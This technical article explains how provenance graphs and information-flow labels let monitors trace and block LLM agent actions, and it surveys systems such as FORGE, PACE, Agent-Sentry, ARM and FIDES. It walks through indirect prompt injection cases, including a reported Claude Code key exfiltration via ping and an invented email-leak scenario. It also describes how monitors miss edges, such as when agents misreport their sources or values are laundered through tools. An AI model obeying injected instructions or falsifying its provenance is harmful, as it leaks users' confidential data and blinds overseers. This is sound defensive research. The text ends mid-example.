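# Provenance graphs for tracing what influenced the actions of LLM agents

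## What it means to trace an agent's action to its sources

Provenance is the record of where something came from and what happened to it on the way. The provenance of a data file, for example, covers the inputs behind it and the programs that transformed them. A provenance graph stores such a record as a network of points and arrows. In a system built from large language models (LLMs), the points are the messages, tool results and actions of a single run, and each arrow leads from one item to another that it may have influenced. After an incident, engineers can follow the arrows backwards from a harmful action to the items that may have influenced it. A program can also trace an action just before it takes effect and block it if its history breaks a rule.

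An LLM on its own turns text into text. An LLM agent is a program that lets a model pursue a task by acting. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid software, in which a model plans and carries out the steps, a memory stores earlier knowledge and actions, and tools connect the model to its surroundings. Some tools only fetch information, such as a web search or a file read, while others change something, such as sending an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context window, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The context window also contains the user's request and whatever else the agent has received. In larger systems with several agents, one agent delegates part of a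 task by sending a message to another, which has its own context window and often its own tools.

The context window is also the source of the security problem. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that no method yet separates the two reliably. An attacker who controls a web page or document that the agent will read can therefore plant instructions in it, without access to the agent or the model, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

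Warning the model in its prompt does not reliably prevent this. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document and email the summary, with a prompt that warned it against leaking data. The document contained instructions disguised as a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker. These trials tested only one attack on a small, older model, so they don't establish a general failure rate.

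Inspecting each tool call by itself has a different weakness, which is that the same tool can be safe or unsafe depending on where its inputs came from. Palumbo and colleagues note that a call to send_email may be safe when its body depends only on a public document, and unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands but not for ping, which normally just checks whether a server responds. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the server name that ping looked up, and the lookup then sent the keys to the attacker. The ping was dangerous because its argument came from secret keys and the attacker's text had prompted the call.

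### An example with six events

In an invented example, a company runs a coordinator agent that takes requests, a reader agent that opens files and a mail agent that sends email. A user asks the coordinator to summarise a vendor's offer and email the summary to Dana, who works at a client firm. The coordinator tells the reader agent to open the vendor's document and, for background, an internal price list. The reader agent requests both files at once and sends a summary to the mail agent, which also has the user's original request in its context window.

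An event is one recorded item in a run, and this run has six that matter. For each event, the last column lists the events with an edge leading directly into it.

| Event | What happens | Edges from |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | The user asks the coordinator to summarise the offer and mail the summary to Dana | none |
| e2 | The coordinator instructs the reader agent | e1 |
| e3 | The reader receives the vendor document (untrusted) | e2 |
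| e4 | The reader receives the internal price list (confidential) | e2 |
| e5 | The reader sends its summary to the mail agent | e2, e3, e4 |
| e6 | The mail agent calls send_email with the arguments "to" and "body" | e1, e5 |

A provenance graph is a directed graph whose nodes are events or pieces of data and whose edges run from an influence to what it may have influenced. All the edges in the table are may-depend edges, meaning that the earlier event could have influenced the later one, without proof that it did. An edge runs from e4 to e5 because the price list was in the reader's context window when the reader wrote the summary, whether or not any price ended up in the text. There is no edge between e3 and e4 because the reader asked for both files before it had seen either. If it had opened the price list after reading the vendor's document, the document could have prompted that request,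 and the graph would need an edge from e3 to e4.

The backward slice of an action is the set of all events with a path along the edges to that action. The direct predecessors of e6 are e1 and e5. Those of e5 are e2, e3 and e4, whose only predecessors are e1 and e2. The slice of e6 is therefore {e1, e2, e3, e4, e5}. It includes the vendor's document and the price list, although the mail agent opened neither file. A check of only the mail agent's own tool calls would miss both.

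In a benign version of the run, the summary contains nothing from the price list, and the mail agent takes Dana's address from e1. In an attacked version, the vendor's document contains a hidden instruction to include the internal prices in the summary and send it to an address the attacker controls. The reader follows the instruction and puts the prices and the address in its message, and the mail agent takes "to" from that message. The address has passed from e3 through e5 to e6.

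The slice of e6 is the same in both runs, so a graph of whole events can show that e6 had a risky history but cannot distinguish the attack from the normal case. To tell them apart, a system would have to trace the "to" argument separately from the body and find out which text in the context window the mail agent copied that argument from.

### Labels and how they combine

A slice lists everything behind an action, most of which is usually harmless. To pick out the part that matters, a system marks sources, where untrusted or confidential data enters (here e3 and e4), and sinks, which are actions with an outside effect (here e6). Data from a source carries a label for how far it can be trusted (its integrity) or who may see it (its confidentiality). Taint is the label on anything derived from an untrusted source.

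The summary in e5 draws on two sources with different labels, so a rule has to decide which label it gets. The standard answer comes from Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Write A ≤ B when information with label A may flow into a place with label B. In the simplest system there are two labels, unconfidential and confidential, and the only forbidden flow runs from confidential to unconfidential. Denning then defines the join of two labels, A ⊕ B, as the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. The join must satisfy two conditions:

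- A ≤ A ⊕ B and B ≤ A ⊕ B, so the result is at least as restricted as each ingredient.
- If A ≤ C and B ≤ C, then A ⊕ B ≤ C, so the result is no more restricted than it needs to be.

Denning argues that without the first condition, a system might let a program store a + b in a place where it forbids storing a. The program could then get around the ban by setting b to zero. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has such a join and a lowest label that may flow anywhere. The test at a sink is then a single comparison. A value computed from inputs with labels A₁ to Aₙ may enter a place labelled B only if A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ ≤ B. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is, so a system can check each flow as it happens.

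In the example, each label can be a pair of an integrity value and a confidentiality value. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, and confidential is more restrictive than public. When data is combined, the result gets the more restrictive value on each scale, which is called the join of the labels. The vendor's document is (untrusted, public) and the price list is (trusted, confidential). Neither label ranks above the other, so a single ranking of security levels is not enough here. Their join is (untrusted, confidential), which e5 receives and passes on to e6.

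FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, can enforce a rule that blocks any email to an outside recipient if the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. It uses a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every sensitive action before it runs. Applied to whole events, the rule stops both the attacked run and the benign one, because the benign email depends on the same two files and Dana is also an outsider. Joins only move labels upwards, so a long run can lead to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the system blocks most actions.

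### Tracking and provenance before LLM agents

Denning wrote about ordinary programs, in which every operation is open to inspection. Later researchers applied the same idea to running software and called it taint tracking. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modified the Android phone system to label data from sources such as the GPS receiver or the address book. The label stayed with the data through program variables, files and messages between apps, up to a sink, usually the network connection. Of 30 popular apps tested, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14 percent (the later journal version of *TaintDroid* gives 32 percent), but caused little noticeable delay in ordinary apps. Enck and colleagues also noted a fundamental limit that Denning had already described: a program can leak information through an implicit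 flow, in which the data affects which action the program takes without being copied.

Provenance research began with a different aim, which was to learn how a file came to be the way it is. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006), in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, built PASS, a storage system that automatically recorded the program, input files, command line and software environment behind each file and linked these records into a graph of ancestors. *PROV-DM*, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gave such graphs a common vocabulary of entities (pieces of data), activities (the processes that use or produce them) and agents, which in this standard are the people or organisations responsible. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, extended that vocabulary to a whole Linux machine with a system called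 CamFlow. It creates a new node each time information flows into a file or process, so that the graph never loops back on itself. When two processes share memory, CamFlow cannot detect when one of them writes to it, so it treats any information entering the process as also entering the shared memory. Software that monitors an LLM from outside has much the same limitation, because it can record the model's inputs and outputs but must rely on assumptions about how they are connected.

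### Present, used, or decisive

"What influenced this action?" can mean at least three things. It can mean whether an item was present when the model acted, whether the model used the item's content, or whether the action would have been different without the item. These questions can have different answers and require different kinds of evidence, but people often treat them as interchangeable.

Presence is the easiest to establish, because it only requires a log of the context window, but it can also be the least informative. The PASS developers sorted a small file and found /bin/mount, a program that attaches disks, among the ancestors of the result. The record was correct, because a system library had read a table that mount maintains. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues judged the entry useful to a system designer but distracting to a user, and wrote a tool to remove such ancestors. A context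 window holding dozens of documents will produce many of them for every action.

An output uses a source if material from the source reappears in it, either copied or reworded, so identifying use requires comparing their contents. In the benign run, the summary uses the vendor's document but not the price list, though both were present. In the attacked run, it uses both.

Whether an item made the difference is a counterfactual question, and its answer does not follow from the answers to the other two. Suppose that in the benign run the reader left a favourable remark about the vendor out of the summary because the price list showed that the company's own product was cheaper. The summary contains no text from the price list, but it would have been different without the list. An item can also supply text without making a difference. If Dana's address appears in both the user's request and the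 vendor's document, the mail agent may copy it from one, but removing that one would change nothing because the other still supplies the address.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this separation in the list of edge types in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of provenance for LLM agents. Software can log that a step used an artifact, meaning that the step took it as input. Derivation links one piece of content to another that was made from it. Counterfactual dependence usually has to be inferred, for instance by removing an input and replaying the step. They add that a model's own account of its reasons does not establish what influenced it, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

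May-depend edges show only which sources were present when the agent acted. This is defensible for blocking attacks, because an extra edge may cause the monitor to block a harmless action, as Palumbo and colleagues explain, whereas a missing edge hides part of the history from the policy. The same edges are much weaker evidence for assigning blame after an incident, because they narrow down the possible sources without showing which ones mattered.

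### Provenance does not supply authority

Even a complete answer to all three questions would not show that the user wanted the action. Suppose the user had written, "Mail the summary to the contact named in the offer." The address would follow the same path as in the attack, from the vendor's document through e5 to e6, but the user would have wanted the email sent. Or suppose the user had written that Dana must not see the summary before Friday, and the mail agent sent it to her on Tuesday. The address would come straight from the user's request, even though sending the email that day went against it.

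The same gap appeared in the TaintDroid study. The tracker correctly flagged 105 cases in which apps transmitted labelled data, but Enck and colleagues judged 37 of them clearly legitimate. Deciding whether a transmission was acceptable required knowledge that the labels did not contain.

That knowledge has to come from a policy, a set of rules about which actions and flows are permissible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the job of setting the policy to an authorised user, administrator or developer, and holds that outside content cannot widen permissions on its own. This explains the difference between the two runs in which the address comes from the vendor's document. When the user asks for the contact named in the offer, the request authorises the document to supply one argument of one call. In the attack, the document supplies the address without that authorisation. A provenance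 graph can show that the address came from the document in both runs, and whether a request from the user stands behind the call. But whether that request covers this recipient depends on what the user meant. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee only that FORGE enforces the policy it has, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and records the relevant events faithfully, so an unsafe email that the policy permits will still be sent.

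## Recording events and drawing the edges

The graph in the six-event example came from a complete description of the run. In a real system, the software that builds the graph has access only to each model's input and output text and the tool calls that follow. It must infer from these, while the agents are still running, which earlier events each new event may depend on.

### From call sites to a partial order

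FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues called PCAS in the first version of their paper (February 2026), collects events by instrumenting the program that runs the agents, which means adding code at chosen places where the program calls a model or runs a tool. Some of this code records the event that each call produces and the events that the call consumed. The rest suspends each sensitive call until the reference monitor returns a verdict. The agent still plans and retries as before, and it may still follow injected instructions.

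Sorting the recorded events by time would not show what could have influenced what, because several agents may work at once. Palumbo and colleagues instead use a happens-before relation, which they adapt from Leslie Lamport's work on distributed computer systems. They write u ≺ v when event u occurred before event v and may have influenced it. The relation has three basic sources:

- **Local order:** one entity, such as an agent or a tool, produces u before it produces v.
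- **Message order:** an entity receives the message u before it produces v.
- **Tool order:** the tool call u produces the result v, and v in turn precedes any later event that uses it.

The full relation also includes every pair that follows by chaining these together, so if u ≺ v and v ≺ w, then u ≺ w. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of events are concurrent, meaning that neither precedes the other.

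In the example, e1 precedes e2 by message order, because the coordinator received the user's request before it instructed the reader agent. The reader's file requests precede the two files by tool order. A log sorted by time would list the vendor's document and the price list in the order they loaded, and either order would suggest a dependency that did not exist.

FORGE records edges using one rule for each kind of call site. When a model produces a message, FORGE draws an edge to it from every message in the history that the model received. When a tool returns a result, FORGE draws an edge to it from the message that requested the call. These rules can produce fewer edges than local order alone would. If one file server returned the vendor's document and then the price list, local order would place the document before the price list, but the rule for tool results draws no edge between them.

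The rule for model outputs is well justified because a model computes its output from its context window, its fixed weights and some random sampling, so any other event in the run can influence the output only through that window. But the rule is little help with a single agent that keeps its whole history, because every message then depends on all the earlier ones. The backward slice of an action contains everything the agent has received, much as a plain log would.

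The graph is more informative when agents have separate context windows. Suppose the company in the example also ran a fourth agent, which opened a personnel file while the reader was running but sent nothing to the other agents. In a log, the personnel file would appear before the email. But the file would not be in the email's slice of the graph, so a rule about personnel data would not block the email.

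Recording also has to keep up with the run. FORGE streams its events to the policy engine, so an action could reach the monitor before the record of what led to it. The monitor therefore waits to decide until the engine has received the action's whole backward slice.

### Four ways to draw an edge

Systems draw edges by different methods, and each method produces different errors. FORGE draws an edge from everything in the context window. Other systems match values, follow program variables, or rely on a model's judgement of what influenced what.

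| Method | Condition for an edge | Edges it misses | Edges it adds wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | The item was in the model's context window | Influence through channels that nobody records | Items that the model ignored |
| Value matching | The value of an argument occurs in earlier data | Reworded or translated text, and data that only affected a decision | Chance matches between common values |
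| Variable tracking | A program computed one variable from another | Influence on a plan that the program does not record | Variables that did not affect the result |
| A model's judgement | A model names the item as a source, or two texts are close in meaning | Sources that the model forgets or conceals | Sources that the model invents, and texts that merely share a subject |

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses value matching. Before a tool call runs, PACE freezes the call by storing each argument so that the agent cannot change it. It then looks up each argument in a provenance map, which links the values currently in use to their nodes in the graph. If the map contains the value, PACE reuses its node, and the call inherits that node's history. If not, PACE creates a new node with no link to an earlier source.

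PACE derives the rest of the graph from the structure of the call. It draws an edge from each argument to the operation, and from the operation to each value it returns. When a call writes to a file or another resource, PACE creates a node for the new version, as CamFlow did, and gives it the combined labels of the call's inputs. Li and colleagues note that these rules record only structure, not hidden computation.

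An agent may also disguise a value before sending it. PACE therefore searches each call for altered copies of protected values such as credentials and personal data. It uses a finite set of re-encodings, which are fixed ways of rewriting the same data in other characters. If Ψ is that set, x a protected value and y the text of an argument, the test is:

match(y, x) = 1 if and only if, for some ψ in Ψ, ψ(x) occurs in canon_ψ(y).

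Here ψ(x) is the re-encoded value, and canon_ψ(y) is the argument's text in a standard form suited to that encoding. A match puts a protection label on the argument's node without adding an edge. The monitor can then identify the argument as containing protected data, although the graph does not show how the data got there.

The set Ψ does not cover paraphrase, translation or values the agent has split into fragments. In the attacked run, matching could find the attacker's address, because it passes unchanged from the vendor's document to the "to" argument, but could miss the prices if the reader wrote "just over four thousand euros" where the price list has "€4,180". Li and colleagues' formal guarantee for following a chain of values also excludes text that a model has recomposed without a record of its origin. This is a large exclusion for LLM agents, since much of their work is rewriting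 text.

Matching also has to trace a value past its nearest source. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) tested a basic matching check that only looked for an argument's value in the agent's earlier tool calls. In one scenario, an untrusted email asked for a $50,000 transfer, a formatting tool turned the request into a summary, and the agent tried to email the summary to the finance department. The basic check found the text in the formatting tool's output and allowed the email. A check using a graph that linked the formatting tool's input to the untrusted email blocked it. Chinaei built the scenario by hand and kept the baseline minimal, so the result shows the weakness of one-step matching but not how well a fuller matching system would do.

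Variable tracking avoids searching through text. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES store data in program variables and track it as ordinary code passes it between steps. If the code copies Dana's address from the user's request into the "to" argument, the system can identify the source even if the same address appears elsewhere. But when the code passes a variable to a model, for instance to summarise a document, the system cannot determine how the output depends on each part of the input. It must then treat the whole output as depending on the whole input, or use another method for that step.

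A system can also compare texts by meaning. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and draws an edge when two embeddings are close. This can detect a paraphrase that value matching would miss. But in the benign run, the summary of the vendor's offer might resemble the internal price list because both describe similar products. A short argument such as an account number has little meaning to compare, and a document that only affected a decision may leave no similar text.

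### Asking the agent for its sources

In *AGENT-SENTRY*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) require the agent itself to report where each tool-call argument came from, by adding instructions to its prompt and extra fields to its tool calls. For each argument, the agent gives a set of sources and a derivation type: verbatim if it copied the value, derived if it worked the value out from the sources, or generated if it made the value up.

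Agent-Sentry builds its graph from these reports. The nodes are the user's prompt and the tool calls, and each edge is labeled with the name of the argument that its source supplied. If a single agent did all the work in the example, the edge for the "to" argument would come from the user's prompt in the benign run and from the call that read the vendor's document in the attacked run. If the agent reports its sources correctly, this graph can distinguish the two runs, which a graph of whole events could not do.

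Sequeira and colleagues argue that attacks are hard to disguise in such a graph, because an attacker controls the wording of an injection but not where the resulting value enters the run. That is true of the value's actual source, but the graph records the source that the agent reports. An injection that can make an agent send an email might also make it cite the user's prompt as the source of the address. The researchers acknowledge that noise or an attacker's influence can make these reports unreliable.

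Agent-Sentry therefore compares the reports with the recorded text. If the agent claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, the software checks that the value appears there. It also searches all earlier results from untrusted tools for the value, whatever source the agent named, and ignores values shorter than three characters because they match too easily by chance. These checks can expose an address that the agent copied from the vendor's document and attributed to the user. They are much less effective when the agent has reworded a value, which is when its report would be most useful.

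When the agent names a source that does not exist in the graph, Agent-Sentry labels it unknown and treats it as hostile from then on. The agent may have made a mistake, but the software cannot distinguish a mistake from manipulation. If it trusted unknown sources or left out the edge, a manipulated agent could hide the origin of any value by citing a call that never happened. Treating the source as hostile prevents this, though an honest mistake may cause an unnecessary block.

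Agent-Sentry also uses the graph to measure the length of the chain of untrusted sources behind a value. Suppose an untrusted email names an untrusted file, and the agent opens the file and pays a bank account whose number it finds there. The account number has an untrusted hop depth of two, because the file supplied the number and the email supplied the file name. Sequeira and colleagues regard a depth of two or more as a sign that an attacker has routed an injection through several sources to hide its origin.

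Another option is to have a separate model draw the edges. Sequeira and colleagues report that AgentArmor uses an additional LLM for this, and they suggest training a dedicated provenance model in future work. A second model would not depend on the first model's output about what influenced it, but it would still have to read text that an attacker may have written, and it could draw the wrong edges.

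### ARM's nodes and edges

The graph schema in Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is compact but complete. It has four types of node: tool calls, data items that tools return, individual fields within those items, and tool calls that the monitor refused. Four types of edge connect them.

| Edge type | Runs from | Runs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectOutput | a tool call | a data item | The call returned this data |
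| InputTo | a data item | a tool call | The call used this data as an argument |
| FieldOf | a field | a data item | The field is part of this item |
| Counterfactual | a refused call | a later tool call | The refusal may have influenced the later call |

The first two edge types alternate along an ordinary chain. A call to read the vendor's document returns a data item, which becomes the input to a later call. ARM handles only single agents, so its schema has no node for a message such as e5. ARM automatically adds a Counterfactual edge from a refused call to the next tool call, since the agent may have learned something from the refusal.

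Each data item and field has one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Tool descriptions rank lowest because an outside server may supply them and can change them. ARM follows the edges backwards from a proposed call and takes the lowest trust level among all the data it finds:

MinTrust(v) = the minimum of τ(u) over all data items and fields u that are ancestors of v,

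where τ(u) is the trust level of u. By default, ARM blocks the call if this minimum is below trusted tool output.

ARM gives fields separate nodes, so it can treat parts of one tool result differently. In Chinaei's test, a contact record contained a trusted name and an email address that someone outside the organisation had supplied. The baseline allowed an email to that address because the address appeared in a tool result, but ARM blocked it because the address field had its own untrusted label. Someone has to assign such labels when connecting the tool to ARM; otherwise every field takes the trust level of the whole record.

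The FieldOf edge runs from the field to the record, so the record as a whole can be no more trusted than its least trusted field. If the edge ran the other way, the trusted name would inherit the low trust of the record around it, and labelling it separately would achieve nothing. But under the paper's definition, a backward search from a call that used only the name stops at the field. It does not reach the tool call that returned the record, or any untrusted data that went into that call, so the field's label has to account for that history.

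ARM's evaluation algorithm also takes as input a list of the data items each call used. The schema defines what an InputTo edge means, but the program around ARM must still determine which data the model used. Its developer has the same choice among context, matching, variables and reports. Chinaei's three scenarios test whether the graph supports the right decision once the edges are in place, not how reliably software could supply them with a real model running.

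### Provenance for investigation

Some provenance systems only help people understand a run afterwards. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the W3C standard so that one graph could cover both AI agents and the ordinary computing tasks around them. The standard's agents can also be software, so PROV-AGENT only has to add more specific types:

- **Agents:** an AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent.
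- **Activities:** an AgentTool is one execution of a tool, and an AIModelInvocation is one call to a model.
- **Entities:** a Prompt is what a model call used, and ResponseData is what it produced.

The standard's relations connect these types. A model invocation *used* a prompt, the response *was generated by* the invocation, and the response *was attributed to* the agent. A tool execution *was informed by* the model invocations it relied on. These relations point from a result back to its origin, opposite to the edges in the six-event example.

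Souza and colleagues implemented the model in Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A developer adds one line above a tool's code to make Flowcept record its inputs and outputs, and wraps the language model to capture each prompt, response and model setting. Their example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers are developing an automated process for printing metal parts. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice also influences the decision about the next layer, so one mistake could affect the rest of the part.

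The graph lets an engineer ask five kinds of question about such a process:

1. Which inputs lie behind a decision, back to the first sensor reading?
2. What did the agent decide for a given layer, what scores did it have, and what reasoning did it give?
3. Which prompt and response led to a surprising decision?
4. Which later activities did a decision influence?
5. Where did faulty data originate, and how far did it spread?

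The first three questions require tracing the history backwards. The fourth requires tracing it forwards to find everything a decision may have affected, and the fifth requires both. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. This showed that the graph can connect a decision to its prompt and data, but the answer to the second question includes only the reasoning the model wrote down, which may not be what produced its choice.

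*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit records should cover more of the reasons for an action. It points out that ordinary logs record a file deletion the same way whether the user asked for it or a poisoned document caused it. Its Agent-BOM graph has one layer for lasting components, such as models, tools and stored memory, and another for the goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions of a run. This can make a long attack easier to follow, although the same caution applies to the graph's reasoning nodes.

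### Missing edges and extra edges

For a monitor that blocks actions with a risky history, a missing edge is usually worse than an extra one. If the software fails to draw the edge from the price list (e4) to the summary (e5), the price list disappears from the email's slice. Even a correct rule against sending confidential data outside the company would then fail to block the email.

An extra edge adds an item to the slice, and that item may carry a restrictive label. In ARM, the trust of a call is a minimum over its ancestors, so adding an ancestor can only lower the call's trust or leave it unchanged.

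A missing edge can also matter a great deal in ARM, where Chinaei gives a call with no data among its ancestors the highest trust level, that of system instructions. This makes sense if the call used no outside data, but a call whose inputs the software failed to record gets the same trust level. Agent-Sentry's treatment of unknown sources avoids this problem when the agent cites a source that cannot be found. It does not avoid the problem when the agent cites a real but incorrect source that passes the checks.

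Extra edges are safe only for rules that check the history for something bad. FORGE also supports rules that require something good, such as an approval before a protected action. Suppose the user approves one email to Dana, and an injected instruction later leads the same agent to try to email someone else. The approval is still in the agent's context window, so FORGE's rule for model outputs links it to both emails. A policy that only checks whether the slice contains an approval would allow the second email. The policy has to check that the approval covers that email's recipient and message, because the edge shows only that the approval could have influenced the call.

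### Complete mediation and faithful observation

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for FORGE's guarantee, and similar conditions apply to any monitor that relies on a provenance graph:

- **Complete mediation:** the monitor intercepts every action that the policy covers before the action has an outside effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the policy correctly describe the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities.

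The conditions can fail separately. If the mail agent can send email without going through the monitor, mediation fails, and even a perfect graph will not stop the message. If the monitor intercepts the email but has no record of the price list, observation fails, and the monitor decides based on the wrong history. An incorrect label has a similar effect, for example when the graph includes the price list but marks it as public.

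Whether these conditions hold depends partly on how the system is installed. ARM is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and every tool call is supposed to pass through the proxy. Chinaei acknowledges that the code alone cannot guarantee this and that the operator must make sure no other route exists. FORGE instruments the agent's program at many points, which can cover model calls and messages as well as tool calls, but a developer must include every relevant call site.

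Tools can also do things that their interfaces do not reveal. An agent might call a script that appears only to format a file but also opens a network connection. The monitor records the call to the script but not what happens inside it. Li and colleagues' guarantee for PACE excludes such hidden secondary calls, effects that a tool's description does not mention, and writes that bypass the recorded route. Closing these gaps requires other controls, such as running the script without network access.

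A system that records runs only for later investigation never blocks anything, so it does not need complete mediation, but it still needs faithful observation. An engineer who uses PROV-AGENT to find the origin of a bad print setting will get the wrong answer if the graph is missing the relevant prompt, even if everything else is there.

### Protecting the record from later changes

An audit log is useful only if people can trust that nobody has altered it. ARM protects its log with a hash chain. A hash is a short string computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. Each entry in ARM's log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh, so anyone who checks the chain can detect the change.

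A simple hash chain has a limit, however. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry and then recompute every hash after it. One protection is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach. Another is to use a secret key. Li and colleagues describe a version for PACE in which each entry receives a tag zᵢ:

zᵢ = MACₖ(zᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a tag that nobody can compute without the secret key k, and ‖ joins the previous tag to the new entry. The component that builds the graph does not hold the key, so it cannot forge the log. This design is one of the additional protections for real deployments, and the prototype Li and colleagues tested did not include it.

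Either kind of chain protects only what the software wrote down. If FORGE missed a call site, or an agent gave Agent-Sentry a false source that passed its checks, the log would preserve the mistake as securely as a correct entry. PACE also has a separate verifier rebuild the graph from the log and recheck the decision, which can catch a component that built the graph incorrectly from good records. But Li and colleagues note that the builder and the verifier may share omissions, and if neither has a rule for a certain kind of influence, the rebuilt graph will lack the same edge.

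## Choosing how finely to track

In the example so far, each event had one label, but a label can cover more or less than an event. A system can put a single label on everything in a run, or a separate one on each value inside a tool call. Coarse labels are easy to assign, but they cause the system to block many harmless actions. With finer labels it blocks fewer, but it needs to know more about how each piece of data reached the action.

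### From whole sessions to spans of text

| Unit | What shares one label | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Everything in the run | After e3 and e4, every later action by any agent counts as untrusted and confidential |
| Agent | One agent's context window | The reader and then the mail agent become restricted, but the coordinator does not unless one of them reports back to it |
| Message | One message or tool result | e1 and e2 stay unrestricted, while e5 and e6 do not |
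| Field | One part of a structured result | The file server's own date stamp on the vendor's document can be trusted although the text is not |
| Tool argument | One input to a call | "to" and "body" in e6 have separate labels |
| Program variable | One stored value | A program can pass on the vendor's document without touching the price list |
| Span of text | A sentence or phrase | One sentence of the summary can be confidential and the rest public |

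Labels on messages work much like labels on agents when each model reads its whole context window. The model's output then receives the join of the labels on every message in the window, which is also the agent's label at that moment. Message labels become more useful when the system leaves some messages out before the model runs, because the join then includes only the labels of the remaining messages.

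Field labels use the structure that many tool results already have. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to the tree of fields in a result. A label on one branch covers everything below it. An email's body may contain anything an outsider wrote, but mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, so the two fields can have different labels. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, suggest a similar split because the sender field has a strict format. A strict format makes it harder to hide instructions in a field, but it does not show who chose the value. In Chinaei's test, an outsider had supplied the well-formed email address in the contact record.

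Spans are a practical unit for labeling a model's input, but not its output. Software can label one paragraph of a web page separately from the rest. But the model computes each word of its answer from the entire context window, so software cannot safely assume that a sentence in a summary came from only one document.

### The example at two levels

| What carries the label | Benign run | Attacked run |
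|---|---|---|
| The whole email (e6) | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |
| "to" | trusted, from e1 | untrusted, from e3 through e5 |
| "body" | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |

FORGE's rule blocks both emails because they have the same label at message level. At argument level, a rule requiring a trusted "to" address blocks the attacked email but accepts the address in the benign one.

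The body is still a problem because it inherits the labels of both files in both runs, so a rule against sending confidential data to outsiders such as Dana blocks the harmless summary too. Dropping that rule would be dangerous because an attacker could leave Dana's address unchanged and ask only for the prices to be included in the summary, which would send them to Dana's firm.

Even the trusted label on "to" needs justification. The mail agent wrote the address after reading e5, so under the join rule everything it wrote is untrusted, including an address that matches the one in the user's request. If the user had mentioned two people, a hidden instruction could have made the agent pick the wrong one. The label would be better justified if a component that never read e5 chose the address.

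### How label creep arises

Label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels, follows directly from the join rule. Let Lₜ be the label of an agent's context window after item t has entered it, and ℓₜ the label of that item. Then

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ ⊕ ℓₜ,

and everything the model writes next has the label Lₜ. Since a join never lowers a label, Lₜ₋₁ ≤ Lₜ, and no later item can undo a restriction. For the mail agent, this works out as follows:

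1. The user's request (e1) arrives, and the context is (trusted, public).
2. The summary (e5) arrives, and the context becomes (untrusted, confidential).
3. Suppose the email goes out and the mail tool returns the word "sent". The result of a call inherits the call's label, so even this word is (untrusted, confidential).
4. The user now asks the agent to email Dana the office's opening hours, and includes them in the request. The request is (trusted, public), but e5 is still in the context window. The new email is therefore (untrusted, confidential), and the monitor blocks it.

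With more detailed labels, the restriction builds up gradually. Costa and colleagues also describe a confidentiality label that lists who may read a piece of data. Joining two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists, so text based on one document for {A, B, C} and another for {B, C, D} may go only to {B, C}. An agent that reads enough documents with different lists can end up unable to send its output to anyone. In a system with several agents, a restricted message also carries its label into every context window it enters.

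### Keeping data in variables

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, tries to keep restrictive data out of the context window. Its planner is the part of the agent that uses a model to choose the next tool call. When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. If a field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES inserts the value just before the call runs. The argument then carries the value's label, while the planner's context keeps its lower one.

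Some tasks require reading the hidden content. The planner can open a variable, which raises the label of the planner's context. It can also send a question about the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. This use of an isolated model comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

A single FIDES planner could handle the whole example in three steps:

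1. The planner reads the user's request and asks for both files. FIDES stores the vendor's document in one variable and the price list in another.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise the vendor's document. The summary goes into a third variable labelled (untrusted, public).
3. The planner calls send_email with Dana's address as "to" and the third variable as "body".

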